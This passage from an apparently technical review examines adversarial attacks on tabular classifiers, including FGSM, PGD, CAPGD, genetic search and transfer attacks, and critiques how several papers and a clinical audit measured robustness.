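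*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports an even closer match between FGSM and PGD. Its normally trained neural network has the same scores under both attacks to three decimal places, and the same record counts (46,481 and 16,118). The two attacks also give identical results on a network trained on FGSM examples and on one trained on PGD examples. The paper concludes that robustness transfers well between the two attacks.

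A simpler explanation is that the two attacks produced the same altered records. If the signs of the gradient's components never change inside the allowed region, PGD with enough steps ends at the same corner as FGSM. A fault in the PGD settings could have the same effect. In either case, the PGD test adds no evidence beyond the FGSM test.

### Are the altered records plausible?

He and colleagues also measured how conspicuous each attack's changes were. Their "sparsity" is the share of columns that an attack changed, so high sparsity means that it changed nearly every column, the opposite of the usual meaning. Their "outlier rate" measures how far each altered record moved from its original, given how the columns vary together, although the name suggests the share of altered records that look odd among real ones.

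On most numeric datasets, FGSM, BIM and PGD changed 80% to 100% of the columns, while DeepFool typically changed 17% to 80%. On the census data, outlier rates were about 100% for FGSM, BIM and PGD, 20% to 46% for DeepFool, and 14% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. We would expect this, because a signed step moves every column with a nonzero gradient, while DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack try to keep the total change small.

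Differences among the signed attacks are less reliable. He and colleagues say they compared all three at a budget of 0.3. But on the census data, which has 105 columns after encoding, they report an average ℓ2 distance of 4.42 for PGD against the fully connected network. Moving all 105 columns by 0.3 gives a distance of 3.07. A distance of 4.42 is consistent with the budget of 1 that they had chosen earlier for that attack and network.

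He et al. report that PGD moved breast-cancer records six times as far as BIM on the FT-Transformer (2.11 against 0.34). They attribute the gap to the way PGD searches, but a more likely cause is that the budget chosen for PGD in this case was ten times BIM's (1 against 0.1).

The census data has six numeric columns and eight categorical ones, which one-hot encoding turns into 99 columns. Against the neural networks, FGSM and BIM changed at most 1% of these 99. FGSM moves any column whose gradient isn't zero, so the gradient for the others was almost certainly zero, perhaps because the networks turn the columns back into category codes.

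PGD changed about half of the category columns. He and colleagues attribute this to its projection step, but PGD's random start alone would have the same effect. It pushes each column at 0 randomly up or down, and clipping to valid values undoes the downward pushes, so about half of these columns change. PGD was therefore probably adding noise to the categories rather than searching among them. The results are little evidence of how these networks would classify someone who changed their occupation.

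He and colleagues combined the four measurements into one score, where lower means less conspicuous, to find which attack best balanced success and inconspicuousness. DeepFool did best, and most of its results were both successful and inconspicuous. Carlini and Wagner's attack was inconspicuous but often failed, while the signed attacks succeeded but were conspicuous.

The score is a harmonic mean, which the lowest value dominates. He and colleagues chose it so that a weakness on one measurement would show, but low values are good here, so a good result on one measurement can hide weaknesses on the others. An attack that scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 would get about 0.04, while one that scored 0.2 on everything would get 0.2. The first attack gets a much better score even though it is conspicuous on three of the four measurements. DeepFool might still lead under a different average, since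 its changes were smaller on most measurements, but the score is weak evidence for its lead.

The failures of Carlini and Wagner's attack may also come from its settings. He et al. ran it for 10 rounds of 10 steps, while Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps. None of the four measurements shows whether a record could exist.

### What a search finds that the gradient misses

Later tests require altered records to obey the rules of each table. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) evaluated more than 200 deep-learning models across five uses in finance, healthcare and security, and tried seven defences based on those for images. It uses CAA, the combination of CAPGD and a genetic search described earlier. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the benchmark discards any altered record that breaks a rule.

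In 2025, Djilani and colleagues extended this work to foundation models for tables. They reused three of its datasets: LCLD (1.2 million Lending Club loans), URL (11,430 web links, half of them phishing) and WIDS (91,713 intensive-care patients). The budget was 0.5. Their "robust accuracy" is recall on the class of interest, meaning the share of unpaid loans, phishing links or deaths that the model still detects under attack. It ignores false alarms, so on a fourth dataset one adversarially trained network scored 100% under both attacks by putting every record in that class.

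The table gives this share, in percent, without an attack, under CAPGD and under CAA. The RLN network learns how strongly to regularize each weight, and the STG network learns which columns to ignore. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are the foundation models.

| Model | LCLD (loans) | URL (links) | WIDS (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 11.5 / 10.6 | 77.5 / 62.1 / 60.9 |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |
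| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5 | 95.9 / – / 48.3 | 49.3 / – / 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |

The dashes are there because CAPGD has no gradient to follow in a forest or in XGBoost, so CAA is only the genetic search on those models. *FraudBench* similarly treats CAPGD results on XGBoost as results without an attack, and judges the trees mainly by black-box attacks. Reporting the CAPGD result as a robustness score would give the forest 95.9% on phishing links, even though a search can bring that down to 48.3%.

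Robustness varied greatly between datasets. Under CAPGD, RLN caught almost no unpaid loans but 62.1% of the intensive-care deaths, down from 77.5% without an attack. The forest caught fewer than half of the deaths before the attack, and under CAA it caught only about a fifth of those.

Adding the genetic search to CAPGD barely lowered RLN's accuracy, but it lowered TabICL's accuracy on phishing links from 82.9% to 20.2%. On images, AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by only about two points more than PGD does. A gradient attack alone can therefore be a much worse guide to robustness on tables than on images, even when the model has gradients and the attack follows the rules.

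Even the CAA figures are probably too high on the phishing data. The table uses 100 generations of the genetic search. When Djilani and colleagues increased the number of generations from 50 to 200, the share that each foundation model caught fell by more than half. Extra CAPGD steps made little difference.

A defence can also protect a model against only the gradient attack. Djilani and colleagues hardened TabPFNv2 by replacing some of the labelled records it reads with attacked versions. When they made those versions with CAPGD, the model caught 94.7% of phishing links under CAPGD, up from 47.6%, but only 25.9% under CAA, up from 25.2%. Hardening with CAA instead raised the CAA figure to 69.4%. The CAPGD result resembles that of the image networks that learned to withstand only FGSM.

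### Transfer between networks, trees and foundation models

Djilani and colleagues then tested the CAA examples made against each model on all the others. The table gives some of the loan results, as the percentage of unpaid loans that each target model still caught. VIME is a network pretrained partly by filling in missing values. Where the source and target are the same model, the figure is for a direct attack.

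| Source of the examples | RLN | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| VIME | 7.6 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Random forest | 40.3 | 27.5 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| XGBoost | 30.3 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 24.7 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 9.2 | 22.7 |
| TabICL | 32.9 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 10.1 |

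Attacking the forest directly left it with 27.5% accuracy, but examples made on VIME left it with 6.5%. The direct attack therefore overstated the forest's robustness by at least 21 points. That attack was a genetic search, and it probably didn't run for long enough. Many of its trials would cross none of the forest's thresholds, and so give no information about where to search next. Gradient masking can't be the reason, because the search doesn't use gradients.

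On phishing links, a transfer attack exposed what look like misleading gradients in TabICL. CAPGD on TabICL's own gradients left its accuracy at 82.9%. Examples made on RLN, which shares only its training data with TabICL, left it at 17.5%, slightly lower than the full CAA attack on TabICL did. A tester should therefore add transferred examples to the direct attacks and count as robust only the records that survive all of them.

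Transfer attacks worked better in some directions than in others. On the loan data, examples from RLN and VIME fooled the trees about as well as a direct attack did, or better, but examples from the trees did much less damage to the networks. Examples from the two foundation models had a moderate effect on the trees and on RLN, and almost none on STG. STG caught 65.0% of the unpaid loans under these attacks and 66.0% without an attack. It may not use some of the columns that the other models depend on.

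The results differ on the other datasets. On phishing links, no transferred examples brought the forest below 76.3%. On the intensive-care data, examples made on the forest left RLN unchanged at 77.5%. Djilani and colleagues recommend foundation models as easy substitutes for attacking trees. This advice works best for XGBoost on the intensive-care data, where TabICL's examples brought it down to 56.7% and no other model's examples brought it lower. A direct attack, however, brought it down to 35.7%. On loans, VIME was a much better substitute. These results are too uneven to show that trees are the easiest models to fool on tables, as the decision tree was in the 2016 MNIST tests.

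These transfer results also favour the attacker, because the substitutes and the targets learned from the same data. Djilani and colleagues tested a less informed attacker who has TabPFNv2's public weights but not the labelled loans given to the target as context. The attack left 9.2% when the attacker had the same loans as the target, 32.6% with 10,000 other loans from the same source, and 46.0% with a tenth of the target's loans. On the intensive-care data the figures were 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%, so withholding records protected the model much less there.

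*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tests transfer attacks on TabICL, XGBoost and a newer version of TabPFN, using network traffic data and substitutes that agree with their targets on 98% to 99% of records. It also compares the attack with random noise of the same maximum size, which is a useful control. In one test at a budget of 0.50 standard deviations, the attack evaded XGBoost 64.7% of the time and noise evaded it 26.1% of the time. The attack's success rate alone would therefore overstate how much its search for a perturbation contributed.

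The comparison with noise matters even more for TabICL. On one of the two datasets, the attack's success rate was 35.1 percentage points higher than that of noise at a budget of 0.05, but only 0.6 points higher at 0.50. A gap that small could mean that noise alone breaks the model or that neither the attack nor noise has much effect, so a tester needs both success rates. The attacks could change every column, so these figures measure the models' sensitivity, not what an attacker could do with real traffic.

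### A security score that depends on a substitute

Eniolade proposes a clinical audit whose FGSM test is really a transfer test. The audit covers two datasets, one of 569 breast-tissue samples and one of intensive-care patients whose risk of dying in hospital the model must predict. For each dataset, Eniolade trained a logistic regression, a random forest with recalibrated probabilities, and an XGBoost model hardened by adversarial training. Two of the three AI agents that Eniolade tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, carried out the whole audit correctly from written instructions alone in all 18 of their runs.

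Because forests and XGBoost have no usable gradient, the audit fits a logistic regression to 30% of the training data, uses FGSM on that regression to alter records, and tests the real model on the altered records. It measures the damage by the fall in AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The FGSM score is 1 minus the fall in AUROC.

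| Model | FGSM score, breast cancer | FGSM score, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.767 |
| Random forest | 0.521 | 0.324 |
| XGBoost, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Scores in the middle of the range are worse than they look. Under the formula, a fall in AUROC from 1.0 to 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, not a score near zero as Eniolade writes. All three breast-cancer models had an AUROC above 0.99 before the attack, so the forest's score of 0.521 means that FGSM reduced it to roughly chance. The logistic regression scored 0.004, so its ranking was almost exactly backwards. The audit still gave the forest 71.21 out of 100 overall, enough for a "conditional" verdict.

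The results on the two datasets aren't comparable. The attack budget was 0.05 on standardised columns for the intensive-care data and 0.15 on what Eniolade describes as raw features for the breast-cancer data. If those features really are unscaled, a change of 0.15 is negligible for a cell's area, which runs into the hundreds or thousands, but larger than the entire range of its smoothness.

Eniolade gives two explanations for XGBoost's perfect score. Adversarial training may have made the model resist this attack, or the logistic regression may have found no direction that matters to XGBoost, so that the changes were in effect noise. The same recipe sharply lowered the forest's AUROC on both datasets, so the altered records were not harmless to every tree model. That makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but both remain possible because the audit has no undefended XGBoost model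 for comparison. Even if the first is right, the model was trained on FGSM examples and then passed an FGSM test, which is weak evidence that it would withstand other attacks.

Eniolade suggests reporting the substitute's accuracy on unaltered data. That would catch a useless substitute, but among reasonable substitutes, accuracy is a poor guide to how well attacks transfer. Random noise of the same size as the attack's changes would be a better control, and a query-based search like the one in CAA would test XGBoost without a substitute.

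The overall score also depends on weights from the author's earlier preprint, which are 35% for FGSM, 25% for hiding whose records were in the training data, 20% for accurate probabilities and 20% for distance from the decision boundary. The boundary test takes up to 100 steps of 0.05 toward a record of the other class, so it can move at most 5 units. That is a short distance if the columns are unscaled and areas differ by hundreds, which may be why all three breast-cancer models scored at least 0.974 on this test, including the logistic regression whose predictions FGSM reversed.

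The hardened XGBoost model scored 90.41 on the breast-cancer data, above the 80 needed for the verdict "production". It would miss that threshold if its FGSM score were below about 0.70 instead of 1.000.
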